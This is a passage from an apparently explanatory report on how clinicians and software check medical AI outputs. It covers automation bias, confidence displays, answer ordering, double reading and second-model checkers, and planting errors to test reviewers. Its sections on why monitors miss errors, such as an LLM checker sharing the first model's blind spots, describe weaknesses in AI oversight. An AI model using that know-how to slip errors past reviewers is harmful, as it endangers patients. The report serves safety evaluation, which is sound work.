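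Marking doubtful outputs could direct reviewers' effort to where it is most needed. The most relevant test with physicians is in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the team that ran the GPT-4o trial in Pakistan. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations.

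The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two additions. A statement at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also had a percentage and a coloured light beside it, to show how far to trust that recommendation.

According to the trial's registration, the researchers set the light by prompting three language models to rate their confidence in the recommendation, then averaging the ratings. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had also produced the recommendations, so the rating was only partly a second opinion. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

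Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is encouraging because the physicians needed no extra training and the software could produce the ratings automatically.

As in the team's earlier trial, the score covers all six cases, so it doesn't measure how many errors the physicians caught. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, the benefit on those cases would be about 15 points. But a green or orange light may also have persuaded some physicians to follow good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The registered plan includes a comparison of results by colour, which would help separate these effects. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the statement about accuracy, because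 nobody saw one without the other.

### When the light is wrong

The light can fail by turning red on a correct output or by staying green or orange on a wrong one. The planted errors may have been unusually easy to detect because the researchers had added them to the text, so even GPT-5.1 was rating a mistake it had not made. When GPT-5.1 rates an answer containing its own mistake, it may well repeat that mistake, and the other two models may make it too.

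Averaging can also hide useful disagreement between the models. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests is 90%. If two models rate their confidence in a recommendation at 100% and the third detects an error and rates its confidence at 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange. A physician who saw the three ratings separately would know that one was much lower than the others.

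A single model's stated confidence may be no better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini nearly 1,600 questions on subjects from science to deception. Its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

Reviewers' reactions to the mark matter as much as its accuracy. The first invented reviewer catches 30 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. Suppose a red light marks 35 of those 50 errors and 95 correct outputs, and she catches 30 of the 35 by looking harder. If she still catches 60% of the 15 unmarked errors, her total rises to 39. If she skims the unmarked outputs and misses all 15, her total stays at 30, though she saves a lot of reading, which may be worthwhile.

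The extra misses on unmarked cancers in the breast screening experiment suggest that this risk is real. Marking an output as uncertain also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will question it, since the less experienced French pathologists followed their model even when the reported confidence was low.

A more detailed display isn't necessarily safer either. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, some students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, while the rest saw a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered performance by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among the rest. The researchers had expected probabilities to make students more cautious, but they think a convincing explanation turned the stated uncertainty into false certainty. In the law-school problems, showing probabilities increased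 the share of wrong answers that people corrected by 7.5 points, but reduced the share of right answers they followed by the same amount. They may simply have become more willing to disagree with the model.

The software could also ask the reviewer to judge how likely an output is to be wrong. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested this by asking physicians whether an AI's list of possible diagnoses contained the right one. These physicians diagnosed no more accurately than those who weren't asked, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The study was small and didn't warn them when they were overconfident, so it can't rule out a benefit from asking reviewers for a judgment and then telling them how accurate it was.

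### Answering before seeing the model's answer

If seeing an AI's answer biases people towards it, an obvious remedy is to show the answer later. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several forms of cognitive forcing, including making people decide before they saw the AI's answer. With cognitive forcing, people accepted fewer wrong answers than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least.

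Evidence from clinicians is less encouraging. Neither the heart-sound trial nor the Milan mammography experiment found a clear benefit from having clinicians answer before seeing the AI's output. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer first tended to defer to it more. Among physicians shown a language model's explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy for either physicians or the public. The researchers still favour asking for the user's own diagnosis first, and Zewe describes their idea of then having the AI point out other possibilities.

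Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI*, compared the two orders in 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them. In both groups, the AI also summarized where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and the doctor could discuss the case with it.

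| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources only | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| Doctors who answered first | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, and this difference was significant.

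This result doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safe. The AI alone outscored doctors working without it, so a workflow that encouraged doctors to defer to it would tend to raise their average score. The researchers did not plant any errors or report results separately for right and wrong advice. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%.

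The trial also revealed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. The AI received the doctor's answers along with the case, and they seem to have influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI answered first. If the doctor's first diagnosis is wrong, an AI that has seen it may be more likely to repeat it and falsely reassure her. Software could avoid this by having the AI answer before it sees the doctor's diagnosis, and hiding that answer until she has entered her own.

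### Giving people part of the problem

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues made a more radical change by having people work on pieces of a problem. They tested this on 191 questions for which GPT-5-mini's answers were uncertain, and compared it with showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

Showing people two answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. So people improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and there was little sign that a second answer helped them catch errors.

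In the other arrangement, the model divided each question into smaller ones and answered those. People then supplied their own answers to any part where the model's confidence was below 80%, and could change the rest. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 on very difficult academic questions and 10 on factual questions that required a search. Unlike in the first arrangement, these gains did not come only from people choosing between finished answers. But people could still see the model's proposed answer to each part, which could influence their own. GPT-5-mini also put the final answer together, and could lose a person's correction in doing so.

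Dividing the question did not help people detect deception. The researchers suspect this was because the smaller questions were about what the conversation said, while people needed to judge whether someone in it was being deceptive. Similarly, a doctor might confirm every sentence in a visit note and still not notice that the note as a whole describes a much less worrying illness than the one the patient came in with.

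## Which checks should be left to clinicians, and which should be done another way?

Even with a clearer display, one clinician still has to find the errors, and disagreeing with the model can mean more work and a greater risk of blame for her than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may face blame if the tool turns out to be right.

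In the most common design, a clinician approves every output. A clinician who knows the patient can catch errors that software cannot find, but tends to miss plausible errors and omissions. The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Comment* lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Time may be the hardest to provide, since checking 1,000 notes at five minutes each takes 83 hours.

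### Two checks can miss the same errors

An obvious remedy is a second check. The first invented reviewer in the opening section missed 20 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs (40%). Suppose a colleague who is just as good checks the same outputs. If their misses are independent, he also misses 40% of the 20 errors she let through, so eight get past both of them (16%). If he misses exactly the same errors as she does, all 20 get through (40%), and the hospital has paid for another 83 hours. In general,

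$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 \times m_{2\mid 1}$$

where $m_1$ is the share of errors the first check misses and $m_{2\mid 1}$ is the share of *those* errors that the second check also misses. A hospital that tests the second check by itself learns its miss rate over all errors, which may be quite different.

Reviewers who never confer still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other 25 are hard and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but now both miss the same 12 or 13 errors (25%). The French pathologists' results suggest that models and people overlap in the same way. Working alone, the pathologists missed the cancer in at least 29% of their readings of slides that the model got wrong, and in at most about 15% of their readings of the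 other slides.

In independent double reading, two people judge each case without seeing each other's answer, and a third person or a discussion settles any disagreement. This works well for catching slips and lapses of attention, which usually fall on different cases for different readers, but less well for errors that are hard to see. It doubles the reading time, and settling disagreements adds to that. Disagreements still need to be settled, because if either reviewer's objection were enough to reject an output, the number of correct outputs rejected could rise from 38 to about 74.

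A second reader who has seen the model's answer is much less independent. Working unaided, the NHS breast screening readers described earlier missed 29% of the cancers that the software had overlooked. They missed 61% when they could see its output. If their misses were otherwise independent, two unaided readers would both miss 8% of these cancers, two who had seen the output would both miss 37%, and a pair in which only one had seen it would both miss 18%. The real figures are probably higher, because some cancers are harder for everyone to spot. So a hospital that already pays for two readers could hide the AI's output from one of them until he has recorded his own reading.

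### Using software as the checker

Software can compare a drafted note with the source record. It extracts each drug, dose, allergy and diagnosis, looks for the same item in the chart or transcript, and flags any mismatch. It can also flag an allergy in the chart that the note leaves out. A fixed rule works the same way however plausible a sentence sounds, so it should miss few of the errors that a tired doctor misses. In the paediatric emergency trial, clinicians removed most of the invented additions but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. A program that flagged every ambiguous abbreviation would work best on the errors those clinicians most often missed, so the two checks together could let through even fewer errors than if their misses were independent.

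The comparison takes seconds to run, plus the time a clinician spends on the flags. But it can't find an error in the source. If the mushrooms in Rebecca Green's letter came from a transcription error, a comparison with the transcript would not have flagged them. A comparison with her earlier records might have flagged them as new. The comparison could also run after the clinician signs. That might have caught the false diabetes diagnosis that a distracted staff member noticed but saved anyway.

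A second language model can look for a wider range of errors, including contradictions and conclusions that don't follow from the findings. It receives the draft and the source, and flags doubtful outputs for a clinician. If it flags 60% of the errors and 4% of the correct outputs, she reads 68 outputs instead of 1,000, which takes less than six hours.

But two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, which is also a problem with the traffic light computed from three models' ratings. Both may expand "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" in a letter about a heart valve because that is the more common meaning. Suppose the second model misses 40% of the errors that engineers plant to test it, but 80% of those that the first model makes naturally. If it then checks the notes the reviewer has signed, 16 of the 20 errors she missed will remain, instead of the 8 expected from the test.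 Choosing a model from a different developer may help. Giving the checker information that the first model lacked, such as the pharmacy record, seems safer, because the checker then doesn't have to be more capable than the first model to find its errors.

### Choosing which outputs a person reads

Sorting by risk means giving more scrutiny to cases where an error would do more harm, or where disease is more likely. A hospital might have a doctor read every draft that changes a drug and let routine appointment letters through. If errors are equally common in both groups, reading the riskiest fifth of the outputs finds only a fifth of the errors that full review would, though they should be the ones that matter most. This approach fails when the sorting repeats the original mistake. Any model that mistook the child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug would also classify the drafted reply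 as routine. A crude rule, such as "a nurse reads every message about a vomiting child", doesn't depend on the model getting the diagnosis right.

Referring uncertain cases means that people review only the outputs in which the model has least confidence. How well this works depends on the model's discrimination. With the bell curves used earlier and 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, the 200 least confident outputs would contain about 35 of the errors if the AUC is 0.85, and 22 if it is 0.70. No person would see the remaining errors, in which the model is more confident. But 11% to 18% of the outputs the clinician reads would contain errors, instead of 5%, and the research on rare targets suggests that she might then catch a larger share of the errors she sees.

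Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed a version of this for chest X-rays. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the others, seeing its output only when they are unsure themselves. He bases this on his team's study of 227 radiologists. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure and 90% on another. Yet giving the radiologists its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

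In autonomous use with sampled audits, the model acts and people later check a random sample. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* gives the example of Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. Audits are meant to find recurring faults, and they come too late for most of the patients an error affects. They are also poor at finding rare errors. If one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, 20,000 notes will contain about 20 such errors, and a 5% audit will include about one of them. An auditor who sees the model's answer can miss the same plausible errors as a clinician approving it, but she has few enough cases that she has time to judge each one afresh.

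Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, put these arrangements on a five-level scale. At the first two levels, the AI informs or advises. At the third, it prepares an action, such as an order, which a clinician must authorise for each patient. At the fourth, it carries out defined actions without case-by-case authorisation, and at the fifth it manages care and adapts as it goes. They classify each task separately, so a hospital could let a system renew a long-standing prescription by itself but only advise on a new one. Before a hospital delegates a task, they would want written limits on what the system may do, evidence from the place where it will run, and a way to suspend it. They stress that a hospital need not move up the scale at all.

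The table applies the invented example to these designs, assuming that a clinician spends five minutes on each output she reads and catches 60% of its errors. It leaves out automatic comparison because the result would depend entirely on the kinds of error in the notes.

| Design, for 1,000 outputs with 50 errors | Clinicians' hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician approves everything | 83 | 20 |
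| Two clinicians, independent misses | 167 | 8 |
| Two clinicians, identical misses | 167 | 20 |
| One clinician reads the 200 riskiest | 17 | 44, mostly less harmful |
| One clinician reads the 200 least certain | 17 | 29 (AUC 0.85) or 37 (AUC 0.70) |
| A second model flags 68, one clinician reads those | 6 | 32 |
| Audit of 50 at random | 4 | 48 or 49 |

If the flags helped the clinician recognise every error the second model found, that design would leave 20 errors, the same number as full approval, but take a fifteenth of the time.

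### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for a designed workflow comes from MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. Half of the women, chosen at random, had the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software first assessed each mammogram, then sent it to one radiologist to read or, if the risk seemed higher, to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

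| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the best available sign of what screening missed. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, meaning that it led to no more than 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so its upper end is just inside that limit. Both groups had about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer.

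ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial mentions an interim finding that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That would mean about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so only about one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round or later, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up should help to distinguish these possibilities.

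But when the software in this workflow overlooks a cancer, the mammogram probably loses its second reader, and the remaining reader may be falsely reassured. Based on the NHS readers' figures, two unaided readers would miss about 8% of such cancers, and one reader with AI would miss 61%. The software and the readers' behaviour may have been different in the Swedish programme. Either way, interval cancers did not measurably increase, so the software seems to have helped enough on other mammograms to make up for any harm it did when it overlooked a cancer.

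### Can a reviewer make a good model worse?

All of these designs except autonomous use assume that a person improves the result. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler and the investors Vinod and Neal Khosla argued in JAMA that this assumption will often be false. According to Medical Economics, they claim that where AI alone is consistently more accurate than people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together, and a human who corrects it is likely to make care worse.

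The first invented reviewer shows how that can happen, because she rejects more correct outputs than wrong ones. If she reviews diagnoses, corrects every error she catches, and replaces each correct diagnosis she rejects with a wrong one, the number of errors rises from 50 to 58. If she reviews visit notes, rejecting a correct sentence usually means a minute of retyping. The objection is therefore much stronger for diagnosis than for paperwork.

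Microsoft's study in Science, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), supports the claim that AI can be the better diagnostician. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, worked through 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second model, which holds the full case file, reveals only what the system asks for. It invents plausible results for tests the original doctors never ordered, so that a missing result does not give away that a test was irrelevant. A third model judges the final diagnosis.

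EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and online references | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

MAI-DxO also partly tests whether a model can check itself. One language model plays five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis. In the earlier version of the study, this arrangement raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across different models. For OpenAI's o3, which was already strong, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the arrangement introduced all five roles at once, the result is little evidence about the challenger in particular, but it is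 consistent with the concern that a model has limited ability to check its own best reasoning.

But the figures compare the system alone with doctors alone and don't include doctors who reviewed its answers, so we can't tell from them whether review would have helped or harmed. We can make a rough guess. In 1,000 of the difficult cases, the system would be wrong in 170. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would reject 102 of those, and if her own answer were right 36% of the time, she would correct 37. She would also reject 33 correct diagnoses (4% of 830), for a net gain of only four. She would do worse if the cases the system gets wrong are also harder than average for doctors. With the emergency figures, she would correct 56 errors and replace 32 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. A sensible doctor who disagrees would often order another test rather than insist on her own answer, and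 that could improve both results.

Trials that pair doctors with models partly support the objection. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* cites one in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored slightly higher than the doctors who used it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI working alone less often than expected. So doctors often add little to a strong model, and sometimes slightly worsen its results. This is a weaker claim than the one in JAMA, and the studies rarely count the errors that doctors catch.

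In Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives a reason to use both radiologists and AI tools. He imagines a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. The radiologists will still find some of the 5% that the tool misses, because people and machines make different mistakes. If their misses were independent, the two together would find 99.5%. Radiologists can only add this much if they search the whole scan as if the tool were not there.

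### What the simulated cases leave out

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the journal cases, all of diseases notable enough to publish, included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms. A system that finds a rare disease in 83% of such patients might also flag one in many people with an ordinary headache. The doctors were all generalists, who might normally refer such cases to a specialist. The model that answered questions gave clear, truthful replies in clinical language, but frightened or confused patients often don't.

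The objection that AI has only passed simulated tests is now weaker. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an April study in Science that used actual cases from a Boston emergency department. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between triage and admission. The patients had already been treated, so the study did not test what happens when a nurse acts on the model's answer. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. That should show how well the system works when patients answer for themselves.

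Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will eventually make sense of messy real cases too, but he disagrees with Emanuel and the others about everything else that physicians do. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a similar argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment because someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances and accept the risk. These are good reasons to keep doctors in charge of treatment, but they are not evidence that doctors catch a model's errors. Wachter also co-wrote *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), a commentary on why that vigilance is unreliable. Doctors' own opinion doesn't settle the question either, though 99% of physicians in a survey cited in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates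 clash over who should make clinical decisions* wanted final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

### Systems that need less of the clinician

The law professor Nicholson Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that clinicians are poorly prepared to make sure that AI works for each patient. In an interview with Michigan Law, he adds that often no clinician is there to do it. A tool that can do an ophthalmologist's job doesn't help a town without one if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

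The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an alternative in which developers would test systems with minimal oversight from clinicians, so that regulators could see how the systems perform where expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples once the systems were in use. As long as clinicians remain involved, hospitals would give them clear and limited tasks.

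One of Price's own examples shows the danger of going too fast. An algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings. A good result at one site is therefore weak evidence that a system will work at another, and the small clinics that would gain most from an autonomous system may be the least able to audit it. But the example doesn't favour case-by-case approval either, because a clinician who sees one X-ray at a time could easily take each failure for an isolated mistake. A local test on a few hundred past X-rays with known diagnoses would probably expose the problem before it affected any patient.

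Price's advice to define the human's task seems right whether or not the autonomous systems he describes arrive. For a visit note, software could compare every dose, allergy and diagnosis with the record. The doctor could check whether the note describes the illness she saw and whether the plan is the one she and the patient agreed on, since only the two of them can judge that. Mammograms have to be searched in full, so at least one reader should search the whole image before seeing any marks from the software. If a diagnostic system is clearly more accurate than the doctor on duty, her disagreement with it could trigger another test or a specialist's opinion, so that neither answer is accepted automatically. No trial has compared these arrangements with the ordinary one, in which a doctor approves the AI's output, and the extra tests could cost more than they save if doctors often disagree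 with the system.

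## How can a hospital find out whether its reviewers catch errors?

Whichever of these arrangements a hospital chooses, it has to measure how many errors still get through. Signatures, edits, overrides and staff surveys are easy to collect, but the hospital can't calculate the catch rate from them because they leave out the errors that reviewers missed.

A signature shows who is responsible. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a 2026 commentary on AI scribes, warns against mistaking this responsibility for effective oversight, since clinicians answer for notes they did not fully write. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls reviews "fictional human oversight" when they appear to provide control but provide little.

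An override rate can sometimes expose a reviewer who isn't checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models write and test, points out that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. That holds only over enough outputs. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 60% chance that a batch of 50 outputs contains no errors. A plausible override rate is also weak evidence that a reviewer catches errors. The first invented reviewer rejects 68 of 1,000 outputs and catches 30 of the 50 errors. Someone who rejected 68 outputs at random would have the same override rate but catch only three or four errors.

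Surveys mostly measure opinion rather than whether reviewers catch errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them through self-reports. Nearly all the physicians who missed most of the errors in drafted messages trusted the AI, so they would have reported high trust on such a survey.

Even a log of the errors reviewers find leaves out the ones they miss. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, has physicians list every error they detect in AI-written discharge documents. The lists can show what kinds of error the model makes, but a careless physician would list fewer errors than a careful one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies using AI for research should also record whether each defect was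 found during review, after review or once the output was in use. A hospital that did this would learn about some of the errors its reviewers missed, but not those that nobody ever found.

### What to record

To calculate a catch rate, a hospital has to keep the model's unedited output, the clinician's final decision and a reference answer established later. If the clinician made a judgement before seeing the output, the hospital should keep that too. In the paediatric discharge trial, researchers could count the errors left in signed records only because they had the original drafts. Nobody can make that comparison if the software overwrites the draft when the clinician edits it.

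Recording a first judgement takes time, so a hospital might ask for one in only a random tenth of cases. Visit notes usually have no first judgement, so the hospital would have to compare AI-assisted notes with some that clinicians wrote without the model.

The reference answer should come from a source that the model could not influence, such as a biopsy, a recording of the consultation, or specialists who have not seen the output. Hospitals often lack this answer for the cases where they need it most. Li and Wang (2026) discuss this problem, known as partial verification, in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*. If the model and the clinician both classify a nodule as harmless, probably nobody will biopsy it, and if both are wrong, the error will never appear in the data. The hospital therefore also needs to follow up a random sample of the cases that both classified as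 harmless.

### Better than the model, or no worse than the clinician

With these records, a hospital can apply two tests that Schlicker and colleagues proposed after the heart-sound experiment. They suggest that oversight may count as successful if the clinician and the model together do better than the model alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone.

Suppose clinicians classify 1,000 scans as normal or abnormal, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer. They switch to the model's answer in 40% of the cases where they were right and the model is wrong, and in 60% of the cases where they were wrong and the model is right. The table shows the results with a good model and with the same model after a fault has made it worse.

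| Per 1,000 scans | Good model | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first judgement correct | 800 | 800 |
| Model correct | 900 | 700 |
| Clinician changed from wrong to right | 96 | 72 |
| Clinician changed from right to wrong | 24 | 88 |
| Final decision correct | 872 | 784 |
| Better than the model alone? | No | Yes |
| At least as good as the clinician alone? | Yes | No |

The clinicians respond to disagreement in the same way in both columns, but the process passes a different test in each. Their catch rate improves after the fault, from 36 of 100 wrong outputs to 132 of 300 (44%), because more of the new errors are on scans they can read correctly themselves. A hospital that tracked only the catch rate would think its review was improving, even though patients were getting worse decisions than they would have had without the model.

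Passing "either" test is too lenient a standard. In the last part of the heart-sound experiment, clinicians beat a model that was never right, and were still less accurate than clinicians working unaided. Insisting on both would fail most processes, since teams seldom outperform both the person and the model. It seems more useful to treat the tests as answers to separate questions. If the team does worse than the model alone, reviewers are overruling too many good outputs, and the hospital could ask them to review fewer cases. If the team does worse than the clinician alone, the hospital should probably switch the model off until it has found out why. (Both tests count every error equally, so a hospital would also want to look at the most dangerous errors separately.)

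A hospital often can't learn from published research how clinicians using AI compare with the AI alone. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI did by itself.

### How to plant an error

Reference answers can take months to arrive. With seeded errors, the hospital knows what is wrong with an output before the clinician sees it.

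The hospital has to start with an output it knows is right. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has the tester establish the answer independently, keep a verified copy and then make one known change. The protocol would need validation with clinical cases for use in patient care, but hospitals can easily adopt these steps. Making only one change lets the hospital tell whether a reviewer who rejected the output found the planted error or objected to something else.

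The score depends largely on which errors are planted. Clinicians in the paediatric discharge trial removed most invented details, so a hospital that planted only errors of that kind could conclude that its review worked well even if reviewers missed most wrongly expanded abbreviations. The planted errors should therefore resemble the model's own, in roughly the same proportions, and the hospital will need to audit a sample of real drafts first to find out what those are. The AIM-HEALTH protocol's categories, which include factual errors, omissions and contradictions, would do as a starting list. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists details that clinicians should verify in any note, such as doses, allergies, left and right, and negation (writing "chest pain" for "no chest pain").

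No planted error may reach a patient. The simplest way to ensure this is to use fictional or past patients in a copy of the system that can't send orders. But a doctor can check a real visit note against her memory of the visit, which she can't do for a fictional patient. To test that check, the hospital would have to alter the draft note for a real patient. The software would then have to keep the altered version out of the record whatever the doctor did, show her the change as soon as she signed, and restore the original. If the software failed to keep the error out of the record, a patient could be harmed, so dangerous errors such as wrong doses should be used only with fictional patients.

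Staff should know that tests take place, roughly how often, and who sees the results, but not which outputs are tests. *Known Good, Known Bad* compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit, and a hospital can do the same. If clinicians catch half of the planted errors in ordinary work and 90% when asked to look for them, they can recognise the errors but aren't looking for them. If they catch half both times, telling them to be careful won't help, and they may need better information or a different kind of check.

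When a hospital tests reviewers by planting errors in AI outputs, it should not count an edit as a catch if the edit leaves the planted error in place. The test also has to include some unaltered outputs so that the hospital can measure the false alarm rate. Clinicians should get feedback straight away, partly because they would otherwise blame the model for errors the hospital planted.

Planting errors can also change the performance the hospital is trying to measure. If a model is wrong in 1% of its outputs and the hospital adds errors to another 2%, reviewers see about three times as many errors as before. Research on rare targets suggests they may then catch a larger share of the errors, in which case their test score would overstate how well they did before the tests began.

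### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have run a test like this, called threat image projection, for decades. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software added it. If it did, she has to examine the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Broadbent about people who monitored radar screens.

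*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the projected images. The projection score is therefore reasonable for comparing screeners, but it overestimates how many real threats they would find.

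Unrealistic images probably explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The ratings implied that 34% of projected images looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside a bag. An error that a staff member types into an AI-written note could stand out in the same way if its style doesn't match the rest.

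Whether projection helps screeners find real threats is harder to establish, because all of Buser's screeners worked with it. The best evidence on this comes from students looking for letters. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 of them to find a T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding extra displays that contained a T, with feedback after each, raised the share of ordinary Ts they found without noticeably increasing false alarms. (A single block of extra trials in the middle worked about as well.)

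In the next experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye-tracking in a further experiment suggested that students improved by looking earlier at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, not by inspecting more of the display. If clinicians behave like this, planting wrong doses would help them find wrong doses but not missing allergies. However, students also got somewhat better at finding a letter that appeared in only 20% of the extra displays, so planting a variety of errors might help clinicians find each kind.

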